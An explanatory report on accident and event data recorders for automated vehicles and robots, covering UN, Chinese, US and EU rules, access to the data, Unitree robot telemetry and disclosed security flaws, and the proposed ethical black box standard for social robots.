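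Regulation 157 requires the data to survive an impact as severe as those in the official crash tests. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data even if the car's main power supply has failed. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation, such as erasure, but can choose how. If a car goes back on the road after a minor collision, it will overwrite the entries about the collision after roughly six months of typical use.

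A DSSAD record that the automated system was in control does not show that the system drove badly. To judge that, an investigator needs to know what was in front of the car and how the software interpreted it. Chen and Hynd therefore simplify a little when they write that such a record establishes that the manufacturer, or in Great Britain the company authorised to answer for the system, is liable rather than the person in the driver's seat. In Britain, the car's insurer also normally compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

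### The rules adopted in June 2026

Regulation 185 partly provides this. It covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light vehicles with an automated driving system. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026, which began a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 does not depend on this process, but it binds no manufacturer until a country puts it into national law.

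The DSSAD in these regulations keeps two kinds of record, both described in UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, on which the drafters based the rules. Time-stamped events show when the automated system switched on or off, when the car left the conditions the system was designed for, and when the system fell back to a safer mode because it could not continue. Time-series data are continuous measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the car's motion and sensor information.

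The time series must also include camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction proposed in April, introduced this requirement, and a UNECE amendment from May put the same interval into the global regulation.

If the trigger in the Cruise crash had been the moment the Cruise car hit the woman, 14 seconds of images would have started about four seconds before the Nissan hit her and ended just under two seconds before the Cruise car finally stopped. They would have included more than five seconds of the dragging. The police saw far less in Cruise's video, which was also 14 seconds long but stopped too early.

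Images show what was in front of the car, but not how the software interpreted it. In February 2026 the drafting group agreed on definitions for "detected objects", according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Recording detected objects along with the images would let an investigator compare the two. In the Cruise case, the images would have shown a woman in front of the car, while the software's data placed her beside it.

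The same meeting settled the wording on power and communication failures. This wording matters because the rules allow DSSAD data to be stored outside the vehicle. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the data must be readily available "whether stored on or off the vehicle". A copy on a server survives if the car burns, but the upload needs a working connection, and the company then holds the evidence, as Tesla did in *Benavides*.

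Regulation 185 would not have applied to the car in that case. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, and the regulation covers only systems that can do all the driving in the conditions they were designed for. Many of the cars people loosely call self-driving therefore need only an ordinary EDR.

### The EU's own rules for driverless cars

Before Regulation 185, the EU had already called for event data recorders for automated vehicles in a 2019 law. The European Commission has also had technical rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. These rules cover vehicles that work within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves.

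So far these vehicles have been rare, because a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, which may drive at up to 30 km/h. An EDR is of little use in a car park. A car that knocks over a pedestrian at 10 km/h barely slows down, so the EDR's speed trigger will not respond, and the case will depend on whatever the automated system recorded.

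### China's standard

China's mandatory standard for the DSSAD, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026, a year before Regulation 185 can. It requires the recorder to store data in non-volatile memory on the vehicle, to lock certain records so that newer ones cannot overwrite them, and to let investigators read the data out. On-board storage avoids one of the problems in *Benavides*, where the only copy anyone could easily open was on Tesla's servers, but a severe fire could destroy the record unless the manufacturer keeps a second copy elsewhere.

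The draft that China published for comment went further than the UN rules by including a trigger for hard braking, set at a requested deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). On an icy road, the software may request 6 m/s² and the car may achieve only 2. A trigger based on the request would save this event, along with evidence that the software had tried to stop, while one based on the car's motion would miss it. The request-based trigger would also save cases in which the software braked hard for no good reason, which a crash recorder does not capture unless another car runs into the back.

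In January 2026 China's representative told a UN working party that the country was preparing a broader national regulation on automated driving. It follows the draft global regulation but is more detailed, according to the session report attached to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers that sell in both China and Europe will probably want one recorder that satisfies both rules, so some cars sold in Europe may also meet China's stricter requirements.

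### The American rules

American law does not require an EDR, but nearly all manufacturers fit one. Those that do must follow 49 CFR Part 563, the federal regulation on these recorders. The recorder must save a fixed list of data in a fixed format, and the manufacturer must make sure that a tool for reading it is on sale. The speed trigger is the same as in the UN rule.

US federal rules do not require a DSSAD. Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but no rule specifies which vehicle data they must save. In its January 2026 notice, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft global regulation was feasible, whether it conflicted with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation. Any binding US version would still require a separate rule.

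### Who may read the data

Regulation 160 leaves this question, and the tools and methods for retrieving the data, to national and regional law. The EU's 2019 law requires EDR data to be anonymised and protected against manipulation and misuse. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, in line with data protection law. The EU law gives no separate right of access to an insurer or an injured cyclist, who must rely on national law.

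In the United States, under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an EDR belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. To read the data, anyone else needs their consent or an order from a court or another authority with jurisdiction. There are exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical help and traffic safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity.

The Act protects a private driver fairly well, but it fits automated vehicles badly. American rules exclude audio and video from their definition of an EDR, so the Act would not have covered the camera footage in the *Benavides* snapshot. Also, because a robotaxi belongs to its operator, the Act made Cruise the owner of any EDR data in the car that crashed. The woman the car had dragged would have needed Cruise's consent or a court order to see the data.

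China's standard covers how to read the data, while other Chinese laws determine who is entitled to read it.

The UN's 2026 rules add limited access for the person in the car. According to the guidance on Regulation 185, a vehicle that a human can also drive must be able to show on its own display when the automated system was switched on and off, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. A driver accused of causing a crash could check the screen to see whether the system had been on, without asking the manufacturer, but would still need someone else's help to find out why the system acted as it did.

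### Should a near miss count?

Regulators and manufacturers have argued hardest over what should trigger a recording. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a November 2025 proposal from the European Commission for a trigger based on time to collision, and a paper from a few days earlier setting out manufacturers' and suppliers' position on the idea. Time to collision is the time left before an impact if nobody changes speed, which in the simplest case is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 40 km/h towards a stationary cyclist 20 metres away has 1.8 seconds left. With a threshold of, say, 2 seconds, the recorder would save the event even if the car then stopped in time.

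Near misses are much more common than crashes, so recording them could reveal dangerous software behavior before it hurts anyone. People can also get hurt without contact, for instance when a cyclist swerves to avoid a car and falls. But in city traffic the time to collision is often short even when everyone is safe, and recording every such moment would take up memory and perhaps store pictures of people who were only crossing the road.

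Another weakness of this kind of trigger, and of China's, is that it depends on what the car has detected. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, it calculates no time to collision and makes no request to brake, so the most worrying near misses would go unrecorded.

The working group postponed the question of near misses to a second phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's notes from March 2026. The group also asked for clearer concepts and an explanation of how they would contribute to safety.

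Recorders in lorries and buses may instead save too much data. UN Regulation 169, which covers EDRs in heavy vehicles, includes triggers for sudden deceleration and for the vehicle's last stop. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of car manufacturers and parts suppliers, call these triggers unreliable signs of a crash. They argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a DSSAD must store for several months. They would rather use a detected collision, alongside the firing of restraints or a new independent trigger.

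They are probably right about the "last stop" trigger, because a city bus stops hundreds of times a day and flash memory wears out after a limited number of writes. A proposed change to Regulation 169, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the recorder hold some of this data in volatile memory and write it to non-volatile memory only when another trigger occurs or someone turns off the vehicle's master switch. This reduces wear, but the data is lost if the power fails before either happens.

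The manufacturers' case against recording sudden deceleration is less convincing because, even if most hard stops are harmless, a recorder can keep the latest few and overwrite the rest. Their objection is really to keeping all of them for months.

### How often and how far back

Regulators and manufacturers have also disagreed about how often an EDR should take measurements. In March 2026 the working group chose 10 samples a second over 2 for the next version of Regulation 160. Manufacturers objected to the burden of implementing the higher rate, while regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents.

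A car braking at 6 m/s² from 40 km/h stops in about 1.9 seconds. A recorder taking 2 samples a second gets about four readings in that time, and one taking 10 gets about 19. An investigator can place the start of braking to within half a second at the lower rate, during which the car travels 5.6 metres, and to within a tenth of a second, or 1.1 metres, at the higher rate. The investigator may need that extra precision to tell whether the driver or the software reacted in time.

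NHTSA has already chosen the higher rate for the United States. A company that sells the same model on both continents will have to do most of the work needed to meet it anyway, which weakens the objection about cost. However, the rates for some data were still in dispute in June.

Recording length has caused less trouble than one might expect. In May 2026 the UK transport ministry presented a case from an NTSB investigation in which a driver assistance system gave three stages of warnings before a collision. The first stage lasted 5 seconds and the second 8. A recorder that kept only the last five seconds would have missed the start of that sequence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA themselves then proposed storing drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240. Each warning is a short entry, so even ten minutes of warnings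 need very little memory.

These additions drew mixed responses at an April 2026 meeting described in UNECE's *UN R160*. Germany supported them because driver assistance systems already play a part in accidents. The American carmakers' association stressed that an EDR was not meant to be a research tool. The United Kingdom asked for more time and research, and the United States wanted the proposal to go back to the working group. The group plans this round of changes for March 2027 and the next for November 2028, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

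### Fire, and what "readily accessible" means

As of February 2026, the working group had not agreed on whether recorders should withstand fire. The kind of shell that protects an airliner's recorder is heavy and expensive for a device that goes into millions of cars. Uploading the data costs much less, but the upload has to finish before the fire reaches the computer or the antenna, and it leaves the company with the only copy. A small fire-resistant memory for the last few seconds of data might be a reasonable compromise, at least in robotaxis, where there may be nobody inside who can describe what happened.

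"Readily accessible" has also proved hard to define, and in May the group was still planning a separate guidance document on the phrase. The guidance on Regulation 185 requires an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, and recommends an internationally recognised one. An investigator could then read the data with equipment from any supplier, whereas the Florida police had to take a Tesla control unit to a Tesla service centre. However, a public standard only describes the connection and the format, and does not give anyone permission to use them.

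SAFE, an American energy and national security group, told NHTSA that the global regulation could enable surveillance, reverse engineering and forced disclosure of data by standardising access. It wants regulators to require only a "minimal viable" set of data.

A car that stores images each time its recorder is triggered will film many bystanders, and a foreign government could order the manufacturer to hand the images over. This surveillance concern is fair, but it is mainly a reason to control who can open the files and to limit how much the company collects on its servers. A secret format is weak protection, because the manufacturer can read it anyway and a determined intruder may work it out. It reliably keeps out only crash victims and independent experts. Encryption with keys held by an authority would protect the data better and still let investigators read them.

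### A cyclist and a hard stop

Suppose an automated car is driving through a town at 40 km/h when a cyclist pulls out. The software brakes at 6 m/s², and the car stops about 10 metres later without touching the bicycle. The cyclist falls off and breaks a wrist. The car's owner says the cyclist was careless, and the cyclist says the car reacted too late.

Braking alone cannot make an ordinary car's EDR save data. Its speed trigger requires a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and braking at 6 m/s² reduces the speed by only 3.2 km/h in that time. Reaching the threshold would take a deceleration of almost 15 m/s², but tyres on a dry road allow only about 10. Some cars tighten the seat belts with an electric motor when they expect a crash, but this does not trigger the recorder either, because the regulation requires a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag.

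The other rules give a variety of results:

| Recorder | Does it save the near miss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EDR under UN Regulation 160 or 49 CFR Part 563 | No | The speed changes too slowly |
| DSSAD under UN Regulation 157 | Two time-stamped entries, in theory | Requested braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, and the DSSAD records its start and its end, but the system may operate only on roads closed to cyclists |
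| DSSAD under UN Regulation 185 | Probably no images or other time series | The drafters postponed triggers for near misses |
| DSSAD under GB 44497-2024 | Yes, if the final standard kept the draft's trigger | The software requested more than 5 m/s² |
| EDR under the proposed changes to Regulation 160 | Perhaps | A new trigger would cover emergency braking for bicycles |
| EDR under UN Regulation 169, if the vehicle is a lorry or bus | Probably | Sudden deceleration is a trigger |

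Under Regulation 185, the DSSAD would still have recorded when the automated system was activated, so the cyclist could prove that software was driving but not how it had reacted.

The table entry is "perhaps" because the answer depends on which system braked the car. The proposed trigger is activation of the emergency braking system, a separate safety function that brakes when a driver does not. If the automated driving software brakes early enough, the emergency system may never activate, and the recorder may treat the stop as ordinary driving. In February the working group postponed deciding what an EDR should do in an automated vehicle until it had studied the overlap with the DSSAD.

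Suppose the software brakes later and the car hits the cyclist at 30 km/h. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the impact slows the car by only about 1.4 km/h. Braking during the same 150 milliseconds slows it by another 3.2 km/h. The total of 4.6 km/h is still below the trigger, so the EDR may save nothing about a potentially fatal collision unless the car has a pop-up bonnet or a similar device.

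A DSSAD under Regulation 185 should provide a much better record, because a collision is one of its triggers and the images would cover the seconds before and after. But the car has to detect the collision. Cruise's software detected that the car had hit something, but got the position wrong. If a car clips a handlebar, the software may miss the contact, and the cyclist would then have to rely on the operator having kept its ordinary driving logs.

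## Workplace and humanoid robots: EU logging duties and unauthorised access

A robot that carries boxes around a warehouse counts as machinery in the EU, and the recorder rules for vehicles do not cover it. From 20 January 2027, new models fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive and requires machines to keep evidence of changes to their software.

The regulation applies to machines new to the EU market, so a robot sold there before that date does not have to comply. Cars, farm tractors and aircraft have their own laws and are mostly outside it. It also excludes machines specially designed for the police or the military, and research machines specially designed for temporary use in laboratories. Both exclusions are narrow, so a robot dog on general sale is still covered if a police force or a university buys it.

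### What a machine must record

The duties are in Annex III, the regulation's list of essential health and safety requirements. Point 1.1.9 is about "corruption", which means accidental or deliberate interference with the software and data that keep a machine safe. Point 1.2.1 is about control systems. Between them they require four kinds of record:

| Record | Which machines | How long | Who can request it |
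|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions in the software, its settings or the hardware that gives access to it | Any machine with the relevant hazard | Point 1.1.9 gives no period | Point 1.1.9 names nobody |
| The identity of the software needed for safe operation | The same | At all times, in an "easily accessible form" | Point 1.1.9 names nobody |
| A log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale | The same | Five years after the upload | A national authority |
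| Data on the safety decisions of the software | Only machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | One year after collection | A national authority |

The machine must keep evidence of both legitimate interventions, such as a technician's update, and illegitimate ones, such as an intruder's. This is sensible because the machine cannot distinguish a technician from an intruder who has stolen the technician's password.

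The regulation does not list what an entry must contain, so an entry with the date and the new version number might satisfy an inspector without recording who did the work. The two points also do not specify where the manufacturer must store the log or whether it must survive a fire.

The five-year requirement is also loosely worded. The log must be "enabled" for five years after an upload, whereas the decision data must be "retained" for one year, so a manufacturer could argue that a log stays enabled while a ring buffer overwrites its older entries. An authority would probably reject this argument, because it could not then check a four-year-old update. It is less clear how long the log must keep a record of an intervention that uploaded nothing, such as a changed setting, because the five years start from an upload.

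The biggest uncertainty is which robots need a decision record. A robot that keeps learning at work clearly has self-evolving behaviour, but many others use a neural network that the manufacturer trained in advance and then froze. The recitals of Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which explain its aims, describe machines that learn new actions and become more autonomous, which suggests that a frozen network does not count as self-evolving. But the regulation's list of safety components mentions self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", which might include a frozen network. If the narrower reading is adopted, many AI-driven robots will need no record of their safety decisions.

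A technical standard may settle some of this. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft from one of Europe's standards bodies, covers protection against corruption. CENELEC's members had until 27 February 2026 to respond. The catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists the log of interventions among its subjects.

*Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CECIMO, the European machine tool association, asks the EU to postpone these provisions. It warns that people may interpret some requirements differently because the requirements have to fit with other new laws. The complaint is reasonable, since the standard was still a draft a year before the deadline, but a postponement would also have delayed the logging duties. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the regulation left the provisions unchanged.

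### Who may ask, and for what

Only a "competent national authority" can request the five-year log and the decision data under point 1.2.1. It must give reasons, and the records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets Annex III. An accident investigator wants to know why the robot hit someone, which is a different question. A robot can meet every requirement in the annex and still injure a person, for instance because the employer put a shelf where it blocked the robot's sensors.

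Neither point gives access to an injured worker, the employer, the insurer or the trade union. "Exclusively" most naturally limits the manufacturer's duty, and it should not stop a court from ordering disclosure under another law. However, a manufacturer could cite the word to withhold the log until a court rules on it.

The required records also omit much that an investigator would want. The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. But these rules do not require a log of when someone presses the button. If a worker says she pressed it and the robot kept moving, the required records may contain nothing about it. They need not include the robot's speed, position, camera images or fault codes either.

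### An update and an injury eight months later

Suppose a warehouse buys a new mobile robot in mid-2027. On 1 March 2028 a technician updates the software that makes it stop for people. On 1 November 2028 the robot runs into a worker and breaks her ankle.

| Entry | Must it exist? | Until when? | Who can obtain it under the regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician's intervention | Yes | 1 March 2033 | The authority |
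| The version of the safety software uploaded that day | Yes | 1 March 2033 | The authority |
| The version installed now | Yes | Until another update replaces it | Probably anyone with access to the robot |
| Safety decisions on the day of the accident | Only if the robot has self-evolving behaviour | 1 November 2029 | The authority |
| Safety decisions under the old software | Only if the robot has self-evolving behaviour | The last of them until about 1 March 2029 | The authority |
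| Emergency stop presses, speed and camera images | No | No period | Nobody |

Provided nobody had updated the robot again, the version log would show that it was running the technician's update when it hit the worker, but not whether the update was to blame. To judge that, an investigator would want to compare the robot's behaviour before and after the update.

If the robot has to keep decision data, the comparison is possible for a while. On the day of the accident, the data go back to 1 November 2027 and so cover the last four months of the old software. The manufacturer may then delete the oldest data each day, so four months after the accident all the data from the old software may be gone. A workplace accident inquiry can easily take longer than that to reach the question of software. An authority should therefore ask for a copy at once, even if it doesn't yet know whether it will need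 one.

After the robot's software is fixed, the authority may have no old version to compare with the new one, because the logging duties do not require anyone to keep a copy. It would have a date, a version number and whatever else the manufacturer had chosen to record. Old software is also often lost in vehicle repairs.

### The AI Act and the Data Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which in a warehouse is the employer.

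None of these articles now applies directly to AI that counts as high-risk because of its safety role in a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, a manufacturer should now be able to avoid separate assessments under two laws.

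The European Commission must write matching requirements into Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own duties for such products would have started on the same date, so the move itself causes no extra delay. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendment, the new requirements must reflect Article 19, Article 73 (on reporting serious incidents) and the section that contains Article 12, but Article 26 is not listed. The manufacturer's logging duties should therefore return through the machinery rules, but the employer's may not, even though the employer has the robot after an accident.

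The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives more access to the robot's user, meaning the person or company that owns, rents or leases it. The user can obtain, free of charge, the data that the robot generates and that the manufacturer can readily retrieve, and can have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent engineer. The right has exceptions for trade secrets and safety, and may not cover results that the manufacturer's software has derived from the data. The Act does not require the manufacturer to keep data for a set time.

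In the warehouse, the user is the employer. The injured worker can ask her employer to request the data, but an employer who may be liable has little reason to agree. If the employer refuses, she would need a court order or a right under another law, such as data protection law if the data are about her.

### What a Unitree humanoid sent out

The Chinese company Unitree makes comparatively cheap four-legged and humanoid robots, including the G1, a humanoid with cameras, microphones and a laser scanner. Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) and captured its outgoing messages before the robot encrypted them. He founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

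The G1 connected to two servers within five seconds of starting, and reconnected by itself after interruptions. It was set to report its status every 300 seconds. A report from 9 September 2025 contained the voltage of each battery cell, the battery's charge and temperature, the robot's tilt and heading, and the position, temperature and voltage of its joint motors. It also listed which programs were running and how much of the computer's capacity they used.

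That part of the evidence is strong, because Mayoral-Vilches published a sample of the message. His evidence that the robot transmits sound and images is weaker. The study's summary says it transmits audio and visual data, but the detailed chapter describes microphones and a camera that feed data streams inside the robot for "potential transmission", along with software for streaming video to a cloud service. The published sample contains neither sound nor images.

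The low traffic also makes constant streaming to these two servers unlikely. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one and 27,301 bytes to the other. The larger figure averages about 2.5 kilobits a second, far too little for live video and less than an ordinary phone call needs. Mayoral-Vilches also reports a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the same connection. At that rate the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes in ten minutes, roughly 400 times what he counted. The higher rate may be the speed of short bursts.

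The robot's scheduled status reports do not fully explain the byte count. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, so the two or three due in ten minutes would total 14 kilobytes at most. Either the robot was reporting much more often than its settings suggest, or it was also sending something else.

Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out, and no light or sound showed that the robot was recording or transmitting. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, allege that this breaches Articles 6 and 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Those articles require a legal basis for using personal data and notice to the people concerned. The allegation would be strong for voice recordings but is weaker for battery voltages, which are personal data only if someone can link them to a person.

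Unitree gives a different account, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The company says its robots are offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it. Once connected, it says, they send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Unitree also promised not to collect private or sensitive data without consent and to improve control over permissions.

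Both accounts of consent could be true. An owner who types in a Wi-Fi password has authorised a connection, but may not know what the robot will send over it. Readings from every joint are more than "basic" data, though. The two sides also disagree about where the data went, since Mayoral-Vilches says the servers are in China. The G1's settings contain one server address for China and a "global" one for everywhere else. That fits Unitree's account slightly better, but the "global" server could still be in China.

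### What outsiders could reach

*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (Axios, April 2025) covered an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1, an older robot dog, that let outsiders spy on customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said it was intentional, while Unitree called it a security vulnerability. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the management key for another firm's remote-access service. Unitree had stopped making the Go1 about two years earlier, and later models do not use that service.

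Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a different flaw in Unitree's newer models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The flaw was in how the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids set up their wireless connection. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and they published on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

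Bluetooth was not the only way in:

- Anyone on the same local network as a G1 could listen to the messages between its sensors and motors, which the robot did not encrypt, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*.
- At the 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud services that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.
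- NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, describes a weakness that could lead the Go2 and other models to accept altered software updates as genuine.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. He credited Unitree with fixing a related weakness in its cloud service. But The Hacker News could find no confirmed software version that fixes the two new flaws, so owners cannot check whether their robot is safe (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

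The evidence does not justify calling Unitree's robots uniquely insecure. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, contrasts serious flaws across Unitree's range with Boston Dynamics' Spot, which it treats as the benchmark. Some of the difference comes from how hard people have looked, because researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots, which Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum are affordable and easy to get. He and his colleagues also call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. In *SoK* (2025), Surve, Shabtai and Elovici rated three humanoids, including the G1 EDU, at between 39.9 and 79.5 percent for security, and knew of no major public attack on any humanoid.

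### What a reader learns and what an intruder can change

The status reports alone show when the robot is switched on, how hard it is working and whether a motor is overheating. This is mildly useful to the owner's competitors and more useful to Unitree, which could see a joint starting to fail before the owner does. If the joint later gave way and hurt someone, Unitree would hold the reports showing what it could have known.

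The reports are a poor record of the accident itself. They are 300 seconds apart, so the chance that one falls within a given ten-second period is about 3 percent. They would probably show the robot upright and working, then lying on its side a few minutes later.

The robot's sensors capture far more. Anyone with access to its microphones, cameras and laser scanner can overhear conversations, map the building and work out when people come and go. The same data could also be very good evidence of how an accident happened.

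An intruder with complete control of the robot can also write to its storage, and could then:

- delete the entry for the intrusion, along with everything else from that day
- switch off the logging and turn it on again later
- change the clock, so that genuine entries carry the wrong times
- install altered software while the robot goes on displaying the old version number
- add a false entry, such as an update by a technician who was never there.

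The false version number could lead an investigator to test the wrong software and clear it. Makris also warned that an intruder could secretly block later updates, so an owner might believe a dangerous fault had been repaired when it had not.

Reports already on the manufacturer's server can expose some of this, because an intruder who has access only to the robot cannot change them. For instance, they list the running programs, and an unfamiliar name might appear there. Once inside the robot, however, the intruder could make it send false reports. A log can be built to reveal later changes, but this helps only with entries that were accurate when written.

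The possibility of tampering makes a robot's records less trustworthy, even when nobody has tampered with them. Makris was worried that Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a Go2. If officers used footage from such a robot in court, a defence lawyer could fairly ask how they knew that nobody else had been controlling it. A manufacturer facing a claim could also blame an unknown hacker for what its own software did, and an unreliable log would make the excuse hard to disprove.

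Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to turn Bluetooth off. This keeps most intruders away, but if the network has no internet connection, it also stops the robots' reports to Unitree, so the only records of an accident would be on the robot. An owner could regularly copy the logs to a computer where the robot cannot change them.

### The G1 under the 2027 rules

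A G1 that reaches the EU market after 20 January 2027 will probably have to meet the machinery regulation. The regulation deals with intruders only as far as they affect the machine's safety, and its recitals leave risks specific to Wi-Fi to other laws, so it would cover only some of the researchers' findings.

| Finding | Does the regulation cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports sent without telling the user | No | Sending out data does not make the robot move dangerously |
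| Eavesdropping on the local network | No, in most cases | The eavesdropper changes nothing |
| Takeover through a wireless connection | Yes | A connection to another device must not lead to a hazardous situation |
| Acceptance of altered software updates | Yes, if they affect safety | The manufacturer must protect safety software, and the robot must keep evidence of changes |
| Deletion of that evidence by an intruder | Arguably | The regulation protects data that are "critical" for compliance but does not mention the log by name |

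The log is better regarded as critical, though a manufacturer might object that a robot brakes just as well without it. The log's only purpose under point 1.2.1 is to demonstrate compliance, and it cannot do that if an intruder can rewrite it.

However, stronger protection could make the records harder for everyone else to read. The G1 already encrypts its settings, restarts its telemetry programs if someone stops them and resists attempts to examine its software while it runs. Mayoral-Vilches takes this as a sign that Unitree wanted to prevent owners from turning the surveillance off. A more ordinary explanation is that companies use such measures to keep products running and to stop competitors from copying them. Point 1.1.9 gives them another reason, since encryption is an obvious way to protect safety software.

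If a manufacturer encrypts the log as well, an investigator who makes a forensic image of the robot will get files that only the manufacturer can open. The regulation does not require this. A manufacturer can lock the log against changes and still let the owner export a readable copy.

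## A proposed recorder for robots: the ethical black box and its staged accident

The EU's machinery rules will require robots to record changes to their safety software, but most robots will not have to record where they were, what their sensors detected or why they moved. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry a recorder, as airliners do, to continuously log sensor and internal status data.

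Their main reason was that investigators need the data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and nobody can fairly assign responsibility without knowing that. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a recorder. Winfield (2017), in *The infrastructure of life 2*, had already written that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal.

Winfield and colleagues called the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be unethical not to have one, but other writers have taken the word to describe what it records. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) warns that designers must first identify "ethical metrics" to record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder store the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its moral reasoning. The draft standard that followed has no field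 for ethical metrics or the governor's internal states.

Winfield and Jirotka's group concentrates on social robots, which work among people without a safety cage. Their untrained users include children and frail elderly people. Accident data are poor even for industrial robots. Winfield and colleagues found 43 robot accidents since 1984 in one US agency's database, 29 of them fatal, while another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015.

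They also worked through their imaginary care-robot accident to show what a recorder would add. Investigators learn from the log that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's wireless hub, including at the time of the fall, and that its sensors were producing bad data. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant. The log has no entry for the fall, which suggests that the robot never detected it. The log does show that the robot asked aloud several times for help with the connection, but the woman probably did not understand the requests. The investigators recommend a backup connection over the mobile phone network and alerts that go to an engineer instead. The group invented both the accident and the data, so the story does not test the idea.

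### The draft standard

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published version 0.1 of an open standard, which anyone may use without paying. The research project behind it, RoboTIPS, had already built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the draft is incomplete and covers only the data and their format. It defines three types of record:

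| Record | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data (MD) | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, the recorder's name and version, and the contact details of a responsible person |
| Data data (DD) | One | The number of robot data records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go |
| Robot data (RD) | As many as fit | What the robot sensed, decided and did |

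The robot data records form a ring buffer. Once it is full, the newest record sits next to the oldest, and an investigator uses the DD record to find where the sequence begins.

The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands and the robot's replies whenever they occur.

Images take up nearly all the space. The draft's example image is 307,200 bytes, and storing it as hexadecimal text, as the draft requires, doubles that. A robot that ran all day would store 8,640 images, or about 5.3 gigabytes, so a 32-gigabyte memory card would hold six days of records. If each of the other records had about 250 characters, they would take up 11 megabytes a day, and the same card would last about eight years without images.

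### A sample record

This invented record uses the draft's fields. It describes a small wheeled robot that tried to turn away from an obstacle and got stuck.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | This is a robot data record |
| recS | 011:00000nnn | It has 11 fields (nnn stands for the number of characters) |
| ebbD | 2026:11:03 | Date on the recorder's clock |
| ebbT | 14:05:32:000 | Time on the recorder's clock |
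| botT | 14:05:30:000 | Time on the robot's clock, which is two seconds behind |
| batL | 180 | Battery level |
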